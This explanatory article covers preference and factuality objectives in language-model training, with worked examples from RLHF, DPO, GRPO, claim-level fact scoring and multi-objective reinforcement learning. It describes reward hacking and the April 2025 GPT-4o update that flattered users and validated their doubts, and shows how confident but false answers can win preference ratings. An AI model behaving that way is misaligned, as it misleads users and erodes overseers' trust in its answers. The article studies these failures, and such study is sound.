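# Training language models for factual accuracy and human preference as separate objectives

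## Why one preference score is not enough for factual accuracy

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions in ways people find useful. Much of post-training relies on comparisons, in which a person, or another model standing in for a person, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The resulting *preference signal* reflects whatever influenced that choice, including tone, length, layout, helpfulness and, to some degree, truth.

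A judge who does not check a date cannot penalize an answer for getting it wrong. Researchers have therefore added a second training signal, called a *factuality signal*, which measures how well evidence supports the claims in an answer. It often agrees with the preference score, but the two conflict when a false answer reads well or a true one reads badly. They conflict most sharply over *abstention*, where the model answers that it does not know, because this can be the most accurate reply available but few people like receiving it.

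### How preferences become training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a *policy*, written $\pi$. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, and training changes these probabilities.

The classic way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a version in three steps. People write example answers, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained model on them. People then rank several answers to each prompt, and the developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to reproduce those rankings with a numerical score $r(x,y)$. Last, an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy so that its answers earn higher scores. For a pair in which the judge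 preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the reward model's loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two answers score 2 and 1, the model gives a probability of $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ that a judge prefers the first. The loss is the same whether the judge chose $y_w$ for its accuracy or its charm.

During the last step the policy can drift toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. This is one form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. To limit it, the InstructGPT developers charged the policy for moving away from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in pretraining data, the objective becomes

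$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by $0.1 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23$ points.

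The penalty slows the drift, but it does not correct a mistaken reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that maximizes the objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a fluent false answer that the reward model scores half a point above a dull true one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the false answer against the true one rise by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148. So a slight bias in the preference signal can come to dominate what the policy produces.

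The same equation leads to *DPO*, direct preference optimization. Turned around, it expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, so a developer can skip the reward model and train on the pairs themselves:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls to about 0.626. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than PPO-based training with almost no tuning, but left open how overoptimization shows up when there is no explicit reward. DPO is useful for factual accuracy because it works with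 any pairs, so a developer can label the answer with fewer false claims as $y_w$, regardless of which answer a reader would have preferred.

*GRPO*, group relative policy optimization, keeps an explicit reward and compares several answers to one prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, traces it to the DeepSeekMath paper. The policy writes $G$ answers, each receives a reward, and each answer's *advantage* is its distance from the group's average:

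$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. The full objective, written out in *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025), also clips each update so that no token's probability moves too far at once, and subtracts a KL penalty. Four answers with rewards 7, 5, 5 and 3 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, which gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If all four answers score alike, no answer has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy losses, notes that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, was a response to a bias in the original objective that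 can favor longer answers. This bias matters for factual accuracy because a longer answer has more room for error.

### Counting true claims in a long answer

A grader can check the answer to a short question, such as "In what year did the war end?", against a reference. A paragraph is harder to grade because it can be mostly right. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks each claim in a text separately. A language model splits the text into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A search retrieves passages relevant to each claim, and a model decides whether the passages support it. Min and colleagues tested the measure on biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. VeriScore, which Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer published in 2024, extracts only claims that can be verified and takes its evidence from web search.

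Suppose a user asks about Kilimanjaro and the model replies: "Kilimanjaro stands in Tanzania and rises to 5,895 metres. Its highest cone is Kibo. Climbers first reached the summit in 1889, and the volcano last erupted in 1912. Few mountains are more beautiful." VeriScore leaves out the last sentence because it is an opinion, which leaves five claims.

| Claim | What the evidence shows | Verdict |
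|---|---|---|
| Kilimanjaro stands in Tanzania | Same country | Supported |
| It rises to 5,895 metres | Same height | Supported |
| Its highest cone is Kibo | Same cone | Supported |
| Climbers first reached the summit in 1889 | First ascent in 1889 | Supported |
| It last erupted in 1912 | No eruption in recorded history | Not supported |

*Factual precision* is the share of checkable claims that evidence supports, which here is 4/5, or 80%. The *hallucination rate*, here meaning the share of claims that are wrong, is 20%. The *detail level* is the number of supported claims, which is 4. The method checks individual claims rather than whole sentences because a sentence can be half true and half false, as the third sentence of the reply is.

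Precision alone is easy to game. "Kilimanjaro stands in Tanzania" scores 100% and tells the user almost nothing. VeriScore therefore combines precision with a form of recall, which compares the number of supported claims $S$ with a target number $K$:

$$R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}.$$

With $K = 5$, the full reply has $P = 0.8$ and $R_K = 0.8$, so it scores 0.8. The one-claim reply has $P = 1$ and $R_K = 0.2$, so it scores 0.33. Deleting only the false eruption date gives $P = 1$ and $R_K = 0.8$, for a score of 0.89. This ranking is sensible, but it depends on the choice of $K$. The formula also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong height counts the same as a wrong dose in a medical answer. Any error in retrieval or in the final verdict also affects the score.

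Researchers measure human preference more simply than factual accuracy, usually as a *win rate*, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answer to that of a named comparison model. Finding out whether that judge would have noticed the false eruption requires testing.

### What human judges miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early direct test in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave four models from an earlier generation (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two versions of Cohere's Command) prompts from three collections, which asked for news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Adding the human-written reference texts brought the total to 900 outputs. One group of crowdworkers marked each output for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, inconsistency with the request, irrelevance, repetition and refusal. A separate group rated the same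 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important.

The researchers then used Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Six of the ten kinds had an effect. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four kinds rarely occurred, so the result does not mean that people are indifferent to errors such as harmful text. This is a problem for developers who train on such ratings, because the model loses far more by declining to answer than by answering wrongly.

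Annotators also had the most trouble checking facts. Their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect, even though the instructions told the error-checkers to consult Wikipedia or Google. To test whether annotators were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included answers that the same model had written to a different prompt. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but didn't make them less accurate. Annotators still marked them down on factuality, apparently because a bad impression of one quality affected how they judged the others.

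The second experiment varied tone. Hidden instructions told the models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. (Two further instructions made the language simpler or more complex.) Llama 2 13B Chat took the place of the reference texts, and crowdworkers judged 1,500 outputs. The researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves, as an estimate of the true error rates. The figures for factual errors leave out refusals:

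| Tone of the answer | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

For answers written with no instruction, crowdworkers reported an error rate about a fifth of what the researchers found. The fraction was about a tenth for assertive answers and more than half for cautious ones. Crowdworkers rated the assertive answers the most accurate of the three types, while the researchers rated them the least accurate.

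The percentages in the right-hand column are uncertain because they come from small samples. The 300 outputs were split across five kinds of instruction, about 60 for each, so each percentage rests on about six to fifteen faulty outputs. The gap between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for that. The checkers also knew the hypothesis and say their labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong.

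Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This does not show whether confidence raises ratings or good answers merely sound confident, but a reward model trained on the ratings would learn the association either way. Hosking and colleagues saw a hint of this in Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF and which sounded more assertive than the other models at equal quality. They rightly call this evidence preliminary, because the models differed in many other ways. FLAME, a training study from the next year, gave stronger evidence that preference training can damage accuracy, finding that the ordinary version adds false claims.

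Newer work has repeated the main findings in other settings. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on chains of reasoning, some with planted errors, and varied only the tone. Confident wording cut the odds of spotting an error by about 40% (a drop of 0.49 in log-odds). Readers' trust in the explanation and their agreement with its conclusion did not change, so they did not sense that they had been misled. The effect is smaller than the 2023 table might suggest, but the study's design is cleaner because the researchers knew where the errors were.

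Research on summarization usually calls a summary faithful only if the source supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human annotators' labels follow that rule. Five language models rated individual sentences across four widely used benchmarks, and the researchers compared those ratings with the single label that annotators had given each whole summary. The human labels matched the average of the sentence ratings more closely than they matched the strict rule. A manual review confirmed that many summaries labeled "faithful" contained factual errors. Annotators who judge this way would probably pass the Kilimanjaro reply, which is four-fifths true.

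Replacing the human judge with a model, as many developers now do, does not obviously help. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests such judges for bias by altering answers from a human-labelled preference dataset in ways that should not affect their quality. The biases it lists include favouring longer answers, responding to emotional tone instead of correctness, and favouring specific details such as numbers and technical terms. The last bias is especially troubling for factual accuracy, because a judge that favours specific details may reward an invented figure as readily as a real one.

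### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was markedly *sycophantic*, telling users what they seemed to want to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day.

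OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually informative about how a commercial model combines its training signals. OpenAI rates each answer with several rewards based on, among other things, whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these rewards shape the model's final behavior. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

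OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. Some retellings blame the thumbs-up reward alone, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment and gives no weights and no experiment in which it removed one change at a time. In its first statement, from April 29 and reproduced in the company forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had given a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

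The mechanism is at least easy to reproduce on paper. Say the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user-feedback reward scores it 2 points below. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the frank answer wins by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it loses by 0.2. Neither reward has changed, and the preferred behavior has flipped. These numbers are invented, but they show how a signal can stay in the mix and stop having any effect. (A rule that turns several objective values into one number, as this weighted sum does, is a *scalarization*.)

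Sycophancy and factual error are different faults, though a model that agrees with a mistaken user commits both. The failure of OpenAI's checks is the part of this case that applies most directly to factual accuracy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users had responded well. None of the company's pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy. It did test for hallucination, but used the results mainly to track progress and seldom to block a release. Afterwards it promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch.

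### How often current models guess

Leading models in late 2026 know far more than those of 2023, and they still differ enormously in what they do when they do not know. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with short factual questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Its hallucination rate differs from the claim-based one above. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it,

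$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The figure is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it measures the model's tendency to guess.

At the end of October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In September, on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured a large improvement in OpenAI's models, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

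The newer Astra may not give more false answers, even though its rate rose from 50% to 59%. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and a model that learns more has fewer of those. If a model goes from 60% to 70% correct while its rate rises from 50% to 59%, its wrong answers fall from 20 to about 18 per hundred questions.

Definitions matter even more when comparing sources. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The post's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both sources put Astra's rate below Sol's, but they differ widely on how high each rate is.

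For three models, the published figures allow a fuller comparison. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which amounts to the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That score and the hallucination rate are enough to calculate the remaining numbers.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 | 46 |
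| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 | 48 |

Opus gets about seven more questions right per hundred than Carbon, but also about twelve more wrong. Carbon has the higher net score because that score subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. Opus would lead if the penalty were less than about 0.6 of a point.

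## When two objectives can be turned into one reward

Carbon's lead over Opus depends on how many points are deducted for a wrong answer, a number Artificial Analysis had to choose. A developer who trains a model on both a factuality signal and a preference signal has to make a similar choice before seeing the result. Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning examines when such a choice is safe and what it rules out. Researchers in the field worked on dams, traffic lights and drug regimens before they did much work on chatbots, and much of their vocabulary comes from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013).

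### Vector rewards and the reward hypothesis

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An agent takes an action in some state, receives one number as its reward, and moves to a new state. The *return* is the sum of those rewards, usually with later ones counting for less, and the *value* of a policy is its average return. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the reward often comes just once, when the answer is complete. Roijers and colleagues replace the single number with a vector $\mathbf{r}$ that has one entry per objective, so the value becomes a vector as well:

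$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \,\Big|\, \pi\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose three policies answer the same kind of question. Accuracy is factual precision, and preference is the win rate against a fixed comparison model. For simplicity, all answers from a given policy get the same accuracy score and the same preference score.

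| Policy | Style of its answers | Accuracy | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Terse, careful notes | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | Vivid and confident, largely invented | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | A plain paragraph with a fair number of errors | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Two policies can always be ranked on a single score, but with two scores, one policy often does better on accuracy and the other on preference. The scores alone then don't determine which policy is better. Someone has to choose a scalarization, a function $f$ that uses weights $\mathbf{w}$ to combine a policy's scores $\mathbf{V}^\pi$ into one value: $V^\pi_{\mathbf{w}} = f(\mathbf{V}^\pi, \mathbf{w})$.

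Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one scalar reward. The hypothesis allows that people have several objectives, but implies that a designer can always merge them. Roijers and colleagues point out that merging takes two steps. The designer must choose a function $f$ that combines the expected returns on each objective, $\mathbf{V}^\pi$, into one number, and must then find a single reward whose expected return equals $f(\mathbf{V}^\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$. They describe three scenarios in which one of these two steps is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

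### Unknown weights, undecided users and awkward rules

In the *unknown weights* scenario, the form of the rule is clear but its weights are not yet known at training time. The survey's example is a transport system that must limit both delays and pollution. Planners can express both in money, but the price of pollution credits changes daily and a new plan takes too long to compute every morning, so it makes more sense to compute in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price. A company that trains a language model for customers it has not yet signed is in the same position. A medical publisher might put a weight of 0.8 on accuracy, which gives A a score of 0.78, C 0.55 and B 0.42. A storytelling app might put the weight at 0.2, which swaps the scores of A and B. If the company keeps both A and B, it can serve either customer without retraining.

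In the *decision support* scenario, nobody can state the weights, or perhaps even the form of $f$. Suppose a new train line would speed up the transport system but spoil a beautiful view, and the committee in charge disagrees about what the view is worth. Economists could estimate its price from house sales. But people find it much harder to set hypothetical exchange rates than to choose among real alternatives, so the survey recommends showing them the alternatives. Similarly, a product team would probably struggle to say how many points of win rate a point of factual precision is worth, but it could read twenty answers each from A, B and C and form an opinion in a morning.

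Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*. They ask an expert for two bounds on each objective, a target to reach and a limit not to cross. Their algorithm samples many good trade-offs within those bounds, then narrows them to a few that should include one close to the expert's favorite, whatever the expert's unstated weights are. They tested it on radiotherapy planning, engineering design and the personalization of language models. Outside radiotherapy, five options kept over 99% of the full set's utility. That figure measures utility by the expert's stated bounds, so it doesn't show that the bounds were right.

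In the *known weights* scenario, the developer has already decided how to combine the objectives, but the rule is nonlinear, such as "at least 0.5 on both objectives". Turning such a rule into one reward may be possible in theory but still be a bad idea, because the resulting problem can lose a property that standard training algorithms depend on.

### What a weighted sum can reach

A *linear* scalarization is a weighted sum, $f = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^\pi$, with positive weights that add up to 1. If accuracy has weight $w$ and preference has weight $1-w$, the three policies score

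$$A: 0.3 + 0.6w, \qquad B: 0.9 - 0.6w, \qquad C: 0.55.$$

The lines for A and B cross at $w = 0.5$, where both policies score 0.6. At any other weight, one of them scores above 0.6. C therefore scores at least 0.05 below the best policy at every weight. A developer who looks for a compromise by trying weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 will see the best policy change from B to A without ever being C.

Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner choosing among three sites. One site yields only the first of two minerals, another yields only the second, and the third yields both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site because it pleases two groups of clients, even though no pair of mineral prices would make it the most profitable. An owner with that preference is using a nonlinear rule to combine the two objectives, whether or not they realize it.

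One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto front* consists of all policies that no other policy dominates. If a fourth policy D scored (0.5, 0.5), C would dominate it, and the front would be A, B and C. The *convex hull*, which this literature defines slightly narrowly, consists of the policies that score best under at least one weighting of the objectives. Here it contains only A and B, because C lies just below the straight line between them on a graph of the two scores.

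Dropping D is safe under any rule that always counts more of an objective as better, other things being equal, but some rules choose C. If the rule multiplies the two scores, A and B each get 0.27 while C gets 0.3025. If it requires at least 0.5 on both, only C passes. The *Tchebycheff* rule, which the survey uses as its main nonlinear example, penalizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, with a tiny correction term to break ties. With the ideal at (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.35 for A and B and 0.225 for C. Every policy on the Pareto front is optimal under the Tchebycheff rule for some choice of weights.

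This matters only if the objectives conflict in practice. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which presents a method for improving the software around AI agents, uses the Tchebycheff rule for the reason just given, but reports that its fronts were narrow. In one search, two candidates were on the front in early generations, but by the last generation a single candidate was best on both objectives. The rule was still useful there because it rejected candidates that improved one objective by making the other worse.

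### Adding up rewards along the way

Weighted sums are popular for a good reason, which is that multiplication distributes over addition:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\, \mathbf{r}_{k+1}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\, (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{k+1})\Big].$$

Weighting each reward as it arrives and adding up the results gives the same total as weighting the sums at the end. Returns therefore stay additive, so any ordinary algorithm will work.

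With a nonlinear rule, scoring each part of an answer and adding the scores generally gives a different result from adding the rewards first and scoring the total. Suppose an answer has two sentences, and the first earns (1, 0) while the second earns (0, 1). With equal weights, each sentence scores 0.5 and the whole answer scores 1, so both methods agree. With a product, each sentence scores 0, but the whole answer, at (1, 1), scores 1. The survey has a similar example for the Tchebycheff rule, where rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0) score 0 together and −3.03 separately.

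The loss is serious because most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. Under a nonlinear rule, the best next action can depend on the rewards already earned. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which only the lower of two totals counts. An agent can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5) to what it has. Starting from (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which makes the lower total 7 instead of 3. Starting from (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which makes the lower total 5 instead of 4. An algorithm that chooses actions from the current state alone, without using past rewards, cannot get both cases right.

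The difficulty often doesn't arise with language models, because both scores arrive once, at the end of an answer, and don't have to be summed across steps. A developer can then multiply the two scores and pass the product to PPO or GRPO as a single reward. The difficulty returns when a grader scores each sentence separately, or when the rule for combining the scores applies to their averages over many answers.

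The problem also comes back if the developer applies the nonlinearity at the wrong step. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several nonlinear rules inside PPO, including a smooth maximum over the losses for the separate objectives. In theory this should have reached the dents in the Pareto front, but it failed because the transformed quantity was no longer a valid advantage for PPO. Combining the raw scores of a finished answer before computing the advantage avoids that particular failure.

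### One answer or the average of many

The case for C against the crude rule weakens if the developer can toss a coin for every prompt, answering with A on heads and B on tails. The average scores are then (0.6, 0.6), which beats C on both objectives. The product of the averages is 0.36, above C's 0.3025, and both averages clear the floor of 0.5. However, no user receives an answer that scores 0.6, because half of them get an accurate answer that few people like and the rest get a charming one that is 70% wrong.

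The result depends on whether the developer averages first or applies the rule first. Roijers and colleagues call the usual order the *scalarization of the expected return* (SER), and the reverse order the *expectation of the scalarized return* (ESR). Writing $\mathbf{G}$ for the return vector of a single run, which here is the pair of scores for one answer:

$$\text{SER: } f\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big), \qquad\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{G})\big].$$

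| Rule | A | B | C | Mix of A and B, SER | Mix of A and B, ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Floor of 0.5 on both (1 = met) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A weighted sum gives the same result whether you average before combining the objectives (SER) or after (ESR). With any of the other rules, the mix beats or ties with C under SER and loses to C under ESR.

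The survey has a starker example, in which one action gives a reward of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability and another always gives (1, 1). Under a product rule, ignoring discounting, the gamble is worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 by SER and 0 by ESR, while the safe action is worth 1 by both. SER suits a policy that serves the same person many times, because good and bad runs accumulate, while ESR suits one that serves each person once. The survey illustrates this with drug treatment, where a policy that gives one patient full relief with severe side effects, and the next patient neither, may look excellent on average but would satisfy neither patient. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about a drug dose is likewise served only once.

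In 2013 Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on multi-objective MDPs that used ESR. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) covers both criteria but describes SER as more common in reinforcement learning, partly because many methods cannot handle ESR with a nonlinear rule. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) repeats the medical argument that each patient cares about their own outcome, not the overall average.

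Mixing also weakens the case against weighted sums. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomize, and may miss some only if policies must be deterministic. Once mixing is allowed, C is no longer on the front, because the mix dominates it. The survey had likewise concluded that a developer needs the full Pareto front only when the rule may be nonlinear, the developer wants several policies, and those policies can't randomize. Papers on language models sometimes omit the condition about randomizing. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) cites the survey for the claim that linear weights provably miss parts of the front, and proposes changing the weights during training. But language models do randomize, because they sample their answers. The paper's better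 argument is that a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly irregular way, so training may have difficulty finding a policy that exists in theory.

The coin toss is a realistic outcome for a language model. If the starting model gives A-like, B-like and C-like answers equally often, training to the optimum of the KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 0.1$ and an equal-weight sum as the reward leaves about 38% A, 38% B and 23% C. Using the product of each answer's scores instead raises C only to about 41%, because the products differ by just 0.03. A reward of 1 for clearing both floors and 0 otherwise makes nearly every answer C-like. The size of the gap matters less in GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group. If a group holds one answer of each kind, then under both the product and the floor reward, C gets an advantage of 1.41 and A and B each get −0.71.

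Even when the rule applies to each answer, a model can mix styles within one. An answer that alternates A-like and B-like sentences averages (0.6, 0.6) and meets the floor as a whole, though none of its sentences would alone. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, treat this as a general gap in the field. A rule can apply at each step, over each complete run, or to the average of many runs, and these are guaranteed to agree only when the rule is linear. They argue that real harms often occur on several timescales at once.

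Their demonstration is a monthly schedule for three workers of unequal skill and three toxic jobs. A policy trained on whole-month outcomes rotated the workers and kept everyone's dose near the monthly limit, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. One trained on long-run averages protected the two more skilled workers and sacrificed the third. One trained on daily doses mostly left people at the jobs that matched their skills. The researchers then multiplied the three measures together, and the resulting policy gave the least skilled worker the worst job even more often. They read this as a sign that no safe schedule exists for three people. Another likely cause is that each measure adds up the workers' scores, so gains for two workers can outweigh the third one's loss, and multiplying the totals cannot undo that. The experiment used three random seeds and an invented workplace, so it is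 an illustration, and the researchers present it as one.

### How a constraint differs from a weight

A weight sets the rate at which a policy can trade one objective for the other. With equal weights, a policy can make up for losing 0.2 of accuracy by gaining 0.2 of preference, however inaccurate it already is. A constraint sets a limit instead, for example "maximize preference, with accuracy of at least 0.5". In Roijers and colleagues' terms, any policy that meets the constraint outranks any policy that does not, regardless of how well they do on the other objective. Once a policy meets the constraint, further accuracy does not improve its ranking. Developers now train language models with constraints like this.

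Of the three pure policies, C is best under this constraint, since B violates it and A has a lower preference score. But if the constraint applies only to average accuracy, a mix of one third A and two thirds B does better. The mix complies because its average accuracy is exactly 0.5, and its average preference is 0.7, compared with 0.55 for C. However, two thirds of its answers have an accuracy of 0.3.

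The need to randomize is typical of constrained problems, as Szepesvári explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). It is also the reason why a constraint is not just a weight in disguise. The usual way to convert one into the other is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which puts a price on accuracy relative to the limit:

$$\max_\pi \; V_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,(V_{\text{acc}} - 0.5).$$

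At $\lambda = 1$, A scores 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, B scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and C scores 0.6. This is the correct value of $\lambda$, but it leaves A, B and every mix of the two tied. Training with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 could return pure B, which violates the constraint, or pure A, which gives up more preference than the constraint requires. Any lower value favors B and any higher value favors A, so no fixed $\lambda$ singles out the right mix.

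Szepesvári proposes adjusting the constraint's weight in the reward throughout training, raising it when the policy violates the constraint and lowering it when the policy has room to spare. The weight also has to change faster than the policy. In his simulation, which had one state and two actions, updating the policy faster made it swing between its extremes, and he was somewhat surprised that nearly all papers using two speeds had done this. A KL penalty removes the tie between policies, because each weight then has exactly one best policy. That policy still mixes different kinds of answers, and to prevent this a developer has to apply the constraint to each answer.

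### How much of the reward hypothesis survives

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a single reward can capture someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four require that the preferences cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, and satisfy conditions called independence and continuity. The fifth fixes how much a preference between two outcomes shrinks when something else happens first.

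A constraint on averages violates two of them. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small invented environment, but A and B work just as well. Independence means that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. The rule "maximize average preference, with average accuracy of at least 0.5" ranks A above B because B fails the limit. If each is then mixed half and half with A, A stays at (0.9, 0.3) and B becomes the coin toss, at (0.6, 0.6). Both now meet the limit, and the coin toss has twice the preference score, so the rule ranks it above A.

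Continuity requires that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, some mix of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Under the same rule, the mix of one third A and two thirds B beats C, and C beats B. Adding any more B to that mix puts it below the limit and therefore below C, so no combination of that mix and B is exactly as good as C.

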